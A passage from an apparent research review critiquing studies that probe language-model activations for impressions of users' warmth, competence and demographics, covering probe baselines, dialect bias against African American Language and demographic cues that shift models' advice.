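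Deas and McKeown ran the messages back through the models and fitted a logistic regression probe to the MLP activations at each layer. They used five-fold cross-validation. They split the messages into five parts and tested each part with a probe fitted to the other four. The best F1 scores were between 0.75 and 0.90 for warmth and between 0.75 and 0.85 for competence, depending on the model and the amount of training data. Scores rose quickly over the first layers, peaked around or before the middle of the model and then slowly declined. Probes on the residual stream and on attention outputs followed similar patterns.

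Labelling every message warm would give an F1 of about 0.65, and labelling every message competent would give about 0.68, so the lower end of these ranges is only modestly better than using no probe. The probes also outperformed a more demanding baseline at most layers. This was a bag-of-words classifier, which uses how often each word occurs in a message but not word order.

The probes also matched the labels more often than the models' own third-person answers did, and Deas and McKeown conclude that probing is the more reliable method. But the comparison favours the probes, because with the full dataset a probe learned from about 220,000 labelled messages, while the models answered without seeing any examples. Llama-3.1 8B still reached 81% accuracy for warmth, within the warmth probes' range of 80–90%.

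The models' third-person answers, the human annotators and the probes all did better on warmth than on competence. Deas and McKeown suggest a link to the primacy of warmth in human judgement, but the classic evidence for that primacy failed to replicate. Vocabulary is a simpler explanation, since the bag-of-words classifier, which uses only word counts, also did better on warmth, by nearly 20 points.

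### What the probes may have learned

The labels record which trait a model was told to portray, not an impression it had of anybody. A model asked to play an unintelligent user will draw on common ideas about how unintelligent people write, so the probe learns to recognise the model's caricatures. Some of these are crude. For an "insincere, creative" user, OLMo-2 wrote a message greeting a "pretend bot" and asking it to pretend to be helpful. For an "honorable, unwavering" user, Llama-3.1 8B wrote a message humbly requesting enlightenment from a steadfast ally.

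Deas and McKeown's analysis of the messages' wording shows how a probe could succeed by detecting politeness and register (how formal the language is). Llama-3.1 8B's warm users wrote "hello", "could" and "wondering" unusually often, while its cold users wrote "why", "just" and "even". Competent users wrote "provide" and "information", and incompetent ones wrote "dont" and "ur". Politeness is part of what makes people seem warm, so some overlap is legitimate. But a swindler can be courteous, and a competent engineer may leave out apostrophes. A probe that detects only courtesy and spelling would misjudge both, and almost nothing in the generated data would reveal the mistake.

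The probes' advantage over the bag-of-words baseline may come partly from information about style that the baseline never received. Before fitting the baseline, Deas and McKeown removed capitalization and punctuation from the text, which are two of the best clues to register. They also note that competence shows up more in style than in choice of words.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) offers a better example of such a test, although its probes predict which capabilities a query requires. It compares the probes with stronger text classifiers and adds 220 queries with misleading surface cues. On ordinary queries, the Llama 3.1 8B probes got every part of the label right 94% of the time, compared with 83–86% for the text classifiers. On the misleading queries, the probes fell to 60% and the classifiers to 36–39%. So the probes relied considerably, but not entirely, on surface cues. A similar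 test for warmth would use politely worded threats and kind messages with a gruff tone.

Another weakness is that the cross-validation may not have kept any traits out of the training data. The appendix mentions only five folds and default settings. If the split was random, then for each test message from a "caring, unintelligent" user, about 15 of the 19 other messages from users with the same two traits were in the training set. The probe would also have trained on well over a thousand other messages from caring users.

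As with the groups in SCoUT, a probe can do well on familiar traits without finding any general warmth direction. Suppose that each trait i shifts the activations along its own direction vᵢ, of length one and at right angles to all the others. Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 activation values per layer, so 131 such directions fit easily. Now set the probe's weights to

w = (sum of vᵢ over the warm traits) − (sum of vᵢ over the cold traits)

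If trait directions didn't overlap, a probe could score every message with a warm trait from its training data +1 and every message with a cold one −1, yet score 0 on any message with a new trait. Real trait directions surely overlap, since "kind" and "compassionate" users write alike, so a probe fitted to the actual data has probably learned something more general. A researcher could test how well it generalizes by fitting it on 100 warmth traits and testing it on the other 31.

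In their ethics section, Deas and McKeown write that they aren't suggesting that language models actively perceive users and form impressions of them. They offer impressions as a useful analogy for studying bias, encoded stereotypes and sensitivity to the features of a prompt. This wording fits the evidence better than that of some of their numbered findings, where they are less cautious and write, for example, that models "hold" more negative impressions of a dialect.

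### Response quality on real prompts

The generated messages can't show whether the probes pick up anything relevant to actual users, so Deas and McKeown applied their best probes to the opening messages of 2,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat. This dataset contains a million conversations between people and chatbots. They kept only English messages of 10 to 100 words and removed code and tables. Each model answered the messages, and a much larger model, Llama-3.1 405B, rated the answers from 1 to 9.

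They analysed the ratings with ordered logistic regression. For each possible cut-off k, the method models the odds that a rating is above k:

log [P(rating > k) / P(rating ≤ k)] = β₁ × warmth + β₂ × competence + (lengths) − θₖ

Warmth and competence are the probes' output probabilities, from 0 to 1. The regression controls for prompt and response length, and θₖ sets how hard each cut-off is to exceed. For Llama-3.2 1B, the warmth coefficient was 1.07. Since e^1.07 is about 2.9, moving from the bottom of the probe's range to the top multiplies the odds of a rating above any cut-off by about 2.9. If half the responses to the coldest prompts were rated above some cut-off, about 74% of the responses to the warmest prompts would be.

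A similar regression covered hedging. Its coefficients convert into rate ratios, which multiply the expected number of hedge terms in a response.

| Effect of moving from 0 to 1 on the probe | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth: odds of a higher quality rating | × 2.9 | × 1.6 | × 2.1 |
| Competence: odds of a higher quality rating | × 2.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.4 |
| Warmth: rate of hedge terms | × 0.63 | × 0.87 (not significant) | × 1.5 |
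| Competence: rate of hedge terms | × 0.35 | × 0.31 | × 0.50 |

These ratios describe the extremes, and the average differences in quality are smaller. Llama-3.2 1B's answers averaged 6.52 for prompts that its probe labelled warm and 6.08 for the rest. Across all three models and both traits, the gap was about half a point or less on the nine-point scale, and it wasn't statistically significant in half of the comparisons.

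The regression shows only a correlation between probe readings and ratings at similar lengths. It doesn't control for topic or difficulty, and either could explain the correlation. For example, a clear everyday question may get a high warmth reading and also be easy to answer. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), which tests politeness across several models and languages, cites earlier work in which a prompt's topic had more effect than its politeness on how elaborate the response was.

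The association in real prompts does not show that friendly users get better help. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to GPT-4o. Accuracy was 80.8% for the very polite versions and 84.8% for the very rude ones. That gap amounts to two of the 50 questions, so it is weak evidence that rudeness helps. But it does suggest that the association in real prompts comes from something other than tone, or from something other than accuracy.

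The rater could also have produced some of the association. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that model judges may mistake a polite or agreeable answer for a better one. If friendly messages get friendly replies, a rater with this bias would score those replies higher even when they were no more useful. Judges' preference for models of their own family, which *BabelJudge* (2026) lists as another bias, is less of a concern. A Llama model rated two other Llama models here, which could raise both models' scores but wouldn't by itself make either model's answers to warm prompts score higher than its answers to cold ones. Human ratings of even a few hundred answers would help check for rater bias.

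### Hedging

The competence result for hedging seems the most striking in the table. For Llama-3.1 8B the coefficient was −1.18, and e^−1.18 is about 0.31, so the regression predicts less than a third as many hedge terms for the most competent-looking prompts as for the least. Perhaps the model becomes more tentative with users who seem less able.

However, the measure also counts puffery, which isn't uncertainty. Deas and McKeown counted the ten most common terms from each of three lists: hedges, "weasel" words (vague attributions such as "some people") and "peacock" words (puffery such as "legendary"). The counts are also small, around one term per response, and the differences shrink without the regression. Llama-3.1 8B averaged 0.72 terms for prompts labelled incompetent and 0.62 for those labelled competent. The other two models also averaged more terms for prompts labelled incompetent,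 but none of the three differences is significant.

For warmth, the difference in simple averages has the opposite sign from the regression coefficient in all three models. OLMo-2, for example, used fewer hedge terms for warm prompts on average (0.78 against 1.18), but its regression coefficient implies about 50% more. The regression adjusts for length and competence and uses the probe's full range, so the two can differ in sign without any error. Still, a result that depends this much on the method of analysis is too fragile to interpret. The competence result is at least consistent in direction.

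### The probes on unfamiliar text

On real prompts, the probes for Llama-3.1 8B must have labelled users cold but competent more often than any other combination, which affects both regressions. The overall average quality rating of the model's answers must be the same whether one splits the prompts by warmth or by competence. The published averages satisfy this only if the warmth probe labelled at most about a quarter of the prompts warm. The warmth and competence labels agreed on only 28% of the prompts, so most of the rest must have been labelled cold but competent.

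This probably reflects the probe more than the users, because its examples of warmth were messages full of greetings and gratitude, and most people simply type their question. The probe may still order the messages sensibly even where its cut-off is wrong, as with the warmth axis that Schuster and colleagues built for GPT-Neo.

The cues also differed between generated text and real prompts. In the text that Llama-3.1 8B generated, function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "to") were more typical of cold messages. In real prompts, they were the strongest marker of high warmth readings for all three models, and also of low competence readings. So on real prompts, the probes may partly separate chatty, complete sentences from terse requests.

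That would also help explain why the warmth and competence readings are negatively correlated on real prompts, with coefficients from −0.12 to −0.27. Deas and McKeown take the lack of a strong positive correlation as a sign that the probes measure two different things. The probes may well do that, but when people judge individuals, their ratings of warmth and competence tend to have a modest positive correlation, known as the halo effect. A single nuisance attribute that raises one reading and lowers the other would explain the negative correlation just as well.

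### African American Language

The result with the clearest consequences for real people comes from Deas and McKeown's comparison of two varieties of English. Many African Americans speak African American Language (also called African American Vernacular English), while White Mainstream English follows the norms of white Americans.

Deas and McKeown first took 200 tweets in each variety from an existing collection, in which a classifier estimates how strongly a tweet reflects African American Language. For Llama-3.1 8B, that estimate correlated at −0.52 with the probes' competence scores and −0.32 with their warmth scores. Tweets in both varieties scored low on both traits. Deas and McKeown attribute this to the filtering of language models' training data in favour of educational text, but a likelier cause is that the probes were trained on requests to a helpful assistant rather than on tweets.

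Tweets also differ in topic and mood, so the researchers repeated the comparison on parallel texts, which express the same content in each variety. The African American Language versions again scored lower, with t = −24.78 for competence and t = −3.89 for warmth. According to a footnote, these tests ran across five probe variants. If each pair of texts entered the test five times with nearly the same reading, the t values are too large by a factor of about √5. The corrected values would be −11.1 for competence, which is still highly significant, and −1.7 for warmth, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance. The evidence is therefore strong that the probe gives African American Language lower competence scores, but the warmth difference may not be reliable.

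This result could mean that the models' activations link African American Language itself with low competence. It could also mean that the competence probe detects informal writing, and that the texts in African American Language contain more of the features it treats as informal. The second reading is plausible because the users portrayed as incompetent in the generated data used a lot of internet slang and forms such as "gonna". Deas and McKeown point out that these categories include features of African American Language.

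Probes can detect dialect. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, trained logistic regression probes to distinguish African American from Standard American English in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the probes were at least 99% accurate in every model. Any competence probe whose training labels correlate with dialect features can use the same information.

Under either reading, a model that treats informal spelling as a sign of low ability will disadvantage speakers of a dialect that people often write that way. Models also make similar judgments when asked directly. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched texts in the two varieties. The models answered "yes" less often for the African American English version, by 77 percentage points when asked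 whether the text was professional and by 69 points when asked whether the writer was educated. All 19 models showed both gaps. Sixteen also rated the writer as less intelligent, and the average difference across all 19 was 18 points. The test used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg constructed to contain many dialect features, so the gaps may be smaller for everyday writing. Still, their presence in so many models makes it hard to dismiss the probe result as an accident of one training set.

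The same study gives a reason to distrust the quality ratings. A model that judges answers also receives the user's message, so it might give an exchange a lower rating because of how the user writes.

Dialect could also affect answer quality without the model forming anything like an impression of the user. Yang found that all nine models were worse at predicting text in African American English, and that accuracy on reasoning problems was about 3 points lower when the problems were in that dialect. Random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered accuracy by about 1 point or less. So a message in the dialect may get both a low competence reading and a worse answer because the model processes the dialect less well.

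### Labels from people

Labels from people who had read real messages would reduce many of these doubts. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) takes a similar approach with fictional characters. It compares trait directions in a model's activations with human ratings of the characters on more than 380 traits, and finds a matching structure. The ratings are independent of the model, but the raters were judging characters they already knew, not strangers on the basis of a single message.

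*Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum, 2026) provides the closest resource for warmth and competence, a dataset built from social media posts. It has 1,633 pairs of a sentence and a target, such as Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, women or religious people. Four to seven people rated each pair from −3 to +3 on competence and on two components of warmth (trust and sociability). Researchers could use the separate trust and sociability ratings to test whether a "warmth" probe distinguishes an honest person from a friendly one.

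The ratings are less reliable for competence than for trust or sociability. When Ayesh and colleagues repeatedly split the raters into two halves, the average scores of the halves correlated at 0.76 for trust, 0.68 for sociability and 0.56 for competence. If a competence probe did badly on this dataset, it might be partly because the raters disagreed.

The scores also follow general approval. They correlate at 0.61 to 0.71 with whether the post supports or opposes its target, and competence correlates at 0.67 with trust and 0.68 with sociability. A probe could therefore do well just by detecting praise. The 159 pairs on which the dimensions have opposite signs are the most useful for testing. For example, one post likens Trump to an American Hitler, and its raters gave −3 for trust and +2 for competence.

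The larger obstacle is that the ratings describe how a post portrays its target, while Deas and McKeown's probes are supposed to describe the post's author. For example, a vicious post about a politician portrays the politician badly, but may give readers an even worse impression of its author. The dataset could test whether a model's activations represent the warmth of people described in a text, but it can't validate a probe for users. That would require rating the users who wrote real chatbot prompts on the same scales. The 2,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat would be a good place to start, because the probes' readings for them already exist.

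## Evidence from probes for a user's gender, race, age and class

Users can report their own gender, age and education, so labels for these traits, unlike labels for warmth, needn't depend on anyone's impression. But few collections of chatbot conversations include such reports, so researchers have mostly trained probes on artificial messages and then applied them to other kinds of evidence, such as a name, a job or a real person's comments.

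### TalkTuner and its dashboard

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) began this line of work with *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They built TalkTuner, a chatbot interface that displays a probe's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For training data, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write both sides of 13,900 conversations. In a typical instruction, they described the user as male, asked for a conversation that reflected his gender and encouraged creative topics.

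Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of logistic regression probe on the residual stream of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The reading probes used the last token of an added sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", which prompts the model to guess. The control probes used the last token of the user's own message, just before the model replies. On held-out conversations, the reading probes were 94–98% accurate and the control probes 91–96%. Asking the model directly was less informative, as it declined to guess the user's gender in 88% of conversations.

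The dashboard shows each estimate as a percentage. The user can "pin" an attribute to change it, which steers the model along a control probe's direction. To test this, Chen and colleagues steered the answers to 30 questions per attribute towards contrasting groups. GPT-4 could tell which answer was meant for which group 93–100% of the time, compared with 80–93% when they steered with the reading probes. The reading probes were therefore less effective for steering, even though they were more accurate. Some of the changes were unwelcome. When steered towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights from Los Angeles to Hawaii.

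Nineteen people then used TalkTuner to plan a trip, a party outfit or an exercise routine. They strongly wanted to see the estimates (6.1 out of 7 on average) and to have the controls (6.0), although five found the estimates uncomfortable and seven had privacy concerns. Several used the controls to look for bias. When one participant set his socioeconomic status to low, his ten-day Maldives itinerary shrank to eight days. Three participants reported more detailed answers after setting their gender to male.

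After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. A dashboard that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have averaged about 86%, because all 19 participants had degrees and nearly all were between 18 and 34.

Across all turns, accuracy was 70% for men and 59% for women. The probes misclassified three of the six women with more than four turns. One wrote that she didn't own any dresses, and the probes then classified her as a man with little schooling. They classified the other two as men after the women asked about camping or mentioned outdoor activities. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a probe that had learned stereotypes about women would be expected to make these mistakes.

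### What the generated conversations gave away

Like Deas and McKeown's role-played messages, the generated conversations could easily have contained such stereotypes, for example in their choice of topics. Chen and colleagues checked the data by having GPT-4 guess each user's group. Its guesses matched the labels for 88% of the age conversations, 93% of the gender ones and 95% of the status ones. But this check favours stereotyped conversations, because the user's group is easiest to guess in those.

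Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much the text alone revealed about the users. He trained classifiers on short sequences of words and letters from the same conversations, without using any language model's activations.

| Accuracy | Reading probe | Control probe | Text classifier | Text classifier, GPT-3.5 to Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (4 groups) | 98% | 96% | 98% | 88% |
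| Gender (2) | 94% | 91% | 92% | 76% |
| Education (3) | 96% | 93% | 97% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status (3) | 97% | 95% | 96% | 90% |

The text classifier matched the reading probes and slightly outperformed the control probes. It did about as well when it saw only the user's side of the conversation. The last column gives its results when Garg trained it on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama 2 Chat. It did worse there, which suggests that some of the cues came from how GPT-3.5 writes and had little to do with the attribute.

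Garg concludes that the published accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user representation, meaning a part of the activations that carries information about the user. This seems right. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, and Chen and colleagues argued from this that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But accuracy could also rise because later layers make the same verbal cues easier for a linear probe to read.

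Chen and colleagues found better evidence when they tested the probes, without retraining them, on 3,044 Reddit users who had indicated their gender on the site. They gave the model five comments from each user. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for women and men, was 85% for the reading probe and 70% for the control probe. *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by the same team with several models, reports 89.5% accuracy on Reddit comments. Neither report gives a text classifier's score on these comments, but the accuracy of Garg's gender classifier fell to 76% when it was applied to a different chatbot's writing. The probes therefore probably detect more than the habits of role-playing chatbots. However, the reading probe's 85% comes from activations that the model computes after a prompt to guess the user's gender, and ordinary replies involve no such prompt.

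### Training on statements, testing on hints

The Reddit test is an example of transfer, in which a researcher fits a probe to one kind of evidence and applies it to another. A researcher might fit a probe to messages in which users state their gender and then, without refitting it, score a message that contains only a hint, such as "I work as a nurse". If nurses score closer to the female end than plumbers, the activations for these jobs differ along the direction that separates users who said they were women from users who said they were men. A text classifier trained only on the stated genders would have learned nothing about nurses or plumbers. In an example Garg gives from another topic, a text classifier trained to spot true statements about which number is larger was 49% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where guessing gives about 50%. Probes fitted to the number statements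 were 97% accurate on the translations.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, designed their study around transfer. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which users state that they are male or female, Black or White, and rich or poor, in every combination. Some prompts also mention someone with a different attribute, such as a poor user's rich neighbour. Without these distractors, a probe could succeed by detecting the word "rich" anywhere in the message. Another 500 prompts contained ordinary factual and programming questions that disclosed nothing about the user. A quarter of all prompts were translations into ten languages.

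Researchers fitted logistic regression probes to the residual stream at the last token in Magistral (24 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (20 billion), Qwen3 (14 billion) and OLMo 2 (1 billion). At the best layer, AUC exceeded 0.98 for every attribute in the three largest models and 0.92 in OLMo. These scores alone show little, because a phrase like "I'm poor" states the attribute outright, even in a message with distractors. The probes also worked when the user only implied an attribute. In one validation message, a user implies that she is a woman by mentioning her pregnancy, while describing a poor Black man who gave her his seat at a bus stop.

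### Names, jobs and tastes

The gender and race probes transferred almost perfectly to names. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used census records to find common first names for each gender and surnames common among Black and White Americans, and put each name into 25 short messages. In Magistral, the probe's AUC was 0.989 for gender and 0.984 for race.

These messages were about little except the name. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tested names that appeared only in the sign-off of a request. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained to detect the name's gender were at most 72% accurate, and the sign-offs had no effect on the model's outputs. Those probes averaged activations over the whole prompt, which dilutes the signal from a single word, and accuracy isn't directly comparable with AUC. Still, a name mentioned in passing seems to leave a much weaker trace than a name that is the subject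 of the message.

For occupations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the probe's scores for 50 jobs with American labour statistics.

| Rank correlation | Qwen3 | GPT-OSS | Magistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender score and share of women in the job | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Class score and hourly wage | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.43 |

The gender scores closely follow the gender makeup of the workforce, though this doesn't settle whether an accurate base rate counts as bias. The class scores are much less consistent. The table doesn't show that a model classifies a nurse as a woman, because a probe could score every job as male and still rank the jobs in the right order.

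The third test used 59 items, from opera to pickup trucks, which 398 Americans had rated for gender, race and class in an earlier survey. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti took pairs of items that people had rated significantly differently and checked whether the probe ordered them the same way. For GPT-OSS, the probe's order matched people's ratings on 80.3% of pairs for gender and race and 68.3% for class, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement varied a lot by category. For class, it was 89% on pairs of vehicles but only 51% on pairs of clothes. Leaving out pairs that people rated similarly makes the task easier, and some categories contain only a few items.

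None of this shows that the probe's score is about the user. "Nurse" was already close to "she" in word embeddings from 2016, which had no user to represent. In a transformer, attention could carry that association from "nurse" to the last token, where the probe would detect it. The distractors reduce this problem for stated attributes, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report no equivalent test for jobs or tastes. One test would be to compare the gender scores for "I'm a nurse" and "my neighbour is a nurse". If they were the same, the probe would be detecting the word's associations, and it would be misleading to call its score a user representation.

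### The link to training data

OLMo's developers published its training data, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could look for the source of these associations. They searched a sample of ten billion tokens for passages that mentioned each job or sport, and had GPT-5 record the gender of the person doing it in up to a thousand passages per item. A human annotator also labeled 250 of the passages, and GPT-5's labels agreed closely with theirs (a kappa of 0.92). The share of women in the passages correlated with OLMo's gender scores at 0.80 for jobs and 0.78 for sports.

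The training text very likely influenced the associations, but the correlation doesn't show how the model acquired them. As with word embeddings, they may reflect who does a job, what people say about it, or both. Jobs for which these differ would be the most informative. If women held most positions in a job but text mostly described men in it, the probe's score would show whether the activations more closely resemble the workforce or the text. Establishing the cause would still require training models on altered text.

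### Does a favourite sport reveal gender or only a taste in sport?

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti next tested whether hints affect career advice. They used 200 pairs of jobs, each with one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female job, and had a user ask which job would suit them better. In one condition, the user stated their gender. In the other, the system prompt contained a note that the user plays a certain sport, like the notes commercial chatbots store about users between conversations. They had chosen the sports using the probes' gender scores.

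GPT-5 refused over 98% of the requests that stated a gender, but it answered when the prompt mentioned a sport. It recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases with a male-associated sport. The figure for female-associated sports is 62.5%, but the paper describes it in two ways. The main text presents it as the share of male jobs, so the effect of the sport would be about 20 points. The methods section and a caption describe the measure as the share of stereotypical recommendations. In that case, only 37.5% of the recommendations were for male jobs, and the effect would be about 45 points. The second reading fits better with the conclusion that a sport has as strong an effect as stated gender. However, that conclusion compares GPT-5 given a sport with GPT-OSS given a gender, because GPT-5 refused nearly all requests that stated a gender.

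Either effect is large, but it may not come from inferred gender. A boxer might get different advice from a dancer because the model treats the boxer as a man, or because boxing is associated with strength and danger, which suit some jobs more than others. The sport was also the only personal detail in the request for advice, so the model had little else to use. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe GPT-5 as implicitly encoding the user's gender and acting on it. However, they used probes only to help select the sports and had no access to GPT-5's activations, so their data can't support the claim that it encodes gender.

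Some evidence suggests that language models treat hobbies as gender cues. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), models could barely infer gender from anonymised résumés without cultural markers, with an F1 of 0.47. When résumés did contain markers, models inferred gender mostly from leisure and extracurricular activities. But a model that can infer gender from a hobby such as softball when asked may not do so when it gives career advice.

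Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, come closer to linking the two. They wrote pairs of conversations that differed only in whether the user dropped demographic hints, such as a food or a holiday, and then had five open models recommend films. For each pair they measured the size of the change in activations,

‖h(with hints) − h(neutral)‖ / ‖h(request alone)‖

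at layers that affected the recommendations. Across pairs, this measure correlated with the change in the recommended films at up to 0.87. However, the difference between the two activations contains everything that the hints changed, including their topic. A user who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because the model has inferred the user's race or because Kwanzaa has become a subject of the conversation. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

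Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's test with names is better evidence that the model infers gender. When the stored notes included a user's first name, GPT-OSS suggested dance and zumba twice as often for female names as for male ones, and jiu-jitsu and powerlifting more than twice as often for male names. A first name is related to taste in sport almost entirely through the kind of people who tend to have that name. But the test used only ten names, and names can also suggest age and ethnicity.

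Better comparisons could settle the sport question. Baseball and softball involve similar skills but differ in who plays them, so a large difference in advice between the two would point to gender. Stating the user's gender alongside the sport would also help, in a model that answers such requests. If the sport affected the advice mainly through inferred gender, it should matter much less for a user who had already said she was a woman.

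### Conversations with real users

Outside such experiments, hints about users are usually weaker. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) gave models the same requests for advice with different cues to the user's race. They also asked the models to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, 9–36% of the time from a first name, about 10% from dialect, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. A probe might still decode the user's race when the model's answer doesn't reveal it. But the cues also affected the advice differently. Across prompts, the effects of names and stated race correlated at about 0.84, while the effects of dialect correlated with those of the other cues at only about 0.49.

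Probes trained on indirect cues can also reflect how a dataset happened to be collected. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, the probe for indirect mentions of White patients pointed towards Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language among White patients in the paper's data.

Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B using conversations with people who had reported their own demographics. The data came from two collections with about 34,500 conversations in total. The probes generally beat the baselines slightly in some later layers. The best F1 scores were around 0.70 for balanced pairs of groups, where guessing gives about 0.50, and around 0.40 for the full set of groups. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to predict.

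They also added requests for advice to the end of each conversation. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between demographic groups, the largest gap between groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. Recommendations differed by up to $20,000 between individual conversations, and topic best predicted these differences. For example, conversations about job hunting led to lower recommended salaries. Younger people talk about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower figures. As with the sports, a group can receive different advice because of what its members talk about, without the model inferring who they are.

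Most participants in these collections were given a set opening or a suggested type of topic, which may have removed clues that would appear in private use. Still, the results suggest that near-perfect scores on artificial prompts greatly overstate how much a model's activations reveal about a typical user.

### Belief self-distillation

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses no demographic labels. It trains on the language model's own answers to questions about the user, which the paper calls beliefs. The method aims to compress whatever information the model would use to answer those questions into a short vector.

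They first show the model a conversation and ask multiple-choice questions about the user, varying the wording and the order of the options. Averaging the probabilities of the options gives a distribution b, for example 70% male, 28% female and 2% non-binary. They then run the model on the conversation alone, take the last token's activation h at one layer, and compress it from 4,096 numbers to 128 with a learned matrix A:

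v = Ah

A second copy of the model receives the question without the conversation. The researchers add Bv to its activation at the same layer, where B is another learned matrix, and record its answer distribution b̂. Training adjusts only A and B, to minimise

Σ bᵢ log(bᵢ / b̂ᵢ)

summed over the answer options i. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions match. Since the second copy never sees the conversation, anything it needs to know about the user has to pass through the 128 numbers in v.

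The questions cover 13 attributes. Five are demographic or political: gender, continent, education, income and political orientation. The other eight are trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, style of interaction, intent, complexity of reasoning, truth-seeking, emotional state and preferred kind of evidence. The questions don't cover race or age. The training data combined real conversations with a slightly larger number of prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules.

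Holmov and colleagues compared v with the ordinary activation h and with random vectors. To test reading, they trained probes to predict the model's most likely answer. To test steering, they added the difference between two groups' average vectors and counted how often the model's answers changed.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, compressed vector (F1) | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
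| Reading, ordinary activation (F1) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Reading, random vector (F1) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Steering, compressed vector (answers changed) | 78% | 51% | 44% |
| Steering, ordinary activation (answers changed) | 21% | 38% | 21% |
| Steering, random vector (answers changed) | 13% | 27% | 15% |

Compression lost a little information for reading, as expected, since v is computed from h. It improved steering, especially in Llama, but part of this advantage comes from the design, because B was trained specifically to change answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the steering test used the same kind of questions. Steering also wasn't very selective. In Llama, it changed the target attribute 78% of the time and the other attributes 37% of the time on average.

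The labels have a weakness too. The questions about gender had no "unknown" option, so the model had to pick a gender even when the conversation contained no clue. For education, Llama's most likely answer was "university" in 94% of conversations. A probe that predicts these answers shows how the model would answer if asked, but the model may not have computed that about the user beforehand.

Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on messages that began with an explicit statement, such as "I don't have much money". These probes reached an F1 of 0.98–0.99 on similar messages but largely failed to predict the model's guesses about users in the main collection, with an F1 of 0.39–0.43 (chance was about 0.34) and an AUC of about 0.66. Probes trained on the guesses transferred better, with an F1 of 0.58–0.72 on the messages with explicit statements.

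This seems to contradict Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's near-perfect transfer to names, but the tests differ in several ways. Holmov and colleagues used only four phrasings for each attribute value and no third-party distractors, so their probes could more easily have learned the phrasings themselves. They also averaged their results over attributes such as intent and emotional state, which people may reveal in ways that have little in common with an explicit statement. Perhaps most importantly, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's test messages each contained one clear cue and little else. A direction learned from "I'm a woman" can respond strongly to "my name's Amy" and still be of little use for inferring gender from a conversation about fixing a spreadsheet.

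## Evidence from controlled changes to what a user says

Messages from different users usually differ in several ways, including irrelevant ones such as length, so comparing them rarely shows which cue changed a probe's reading. Minimal pairs avoid this problem because each consists of a text and a copy with only one feature edited. A language model computes the same activations each time it receives the same text, so if the probe's reading changes, the edit must have caused it.

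Controlled edits show which cues change a probe's output, but not what the model associates with those cues. An emoji could suggest a woman, a teenager or a good mood, and a probe named after one of these might be responding to another. Almost any edit also shifts the activations a little, so researchers need to compare the effect of adding a cue with the effect of arbitrary edits.

### Scripted conversations in four versions

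In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested the effect of stereotypes with 14,000 scripted conversations that vary the user's stated identity and the topics separately. They objected that the conversations used for TalkTuner's probes mostly conveyed a user's group through stereotypes, so the effect of the stereotypes couldn't be isolated.

Each conversation opens with a greeting, such as "Hi" or "Hi, I'm a teenager". In the next six rounds, the user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. One user loves miso soup (associated with Asian people), another wants a beer (associated with men), and another has friends who joke about their laziness (associated with people of low socioeconomic status). Most of the 404 associations came from social science articles. They include real preferences of a group as well as stereotypes about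 it, so a probe reading that changes with these topics may partly reflect accurate base rates.

| Number of conversations | Neutral topics | Stereotyped topics |
|---|---|---|
| **No stated identity** | 250 | 3,000 (12 groups) |
| **Stated identity** | 3,250 (13 groups) | 7,500 (30 clashing combinations) |

In the clashing combinations, the topics fit a different group from the one the user names. Non-binary appears only as a stated identity, because the researchers found no stereotypes about non-binary people for these topics.

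Neplenbroek and colleagues ran the scripts with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and took four kinds of reading.

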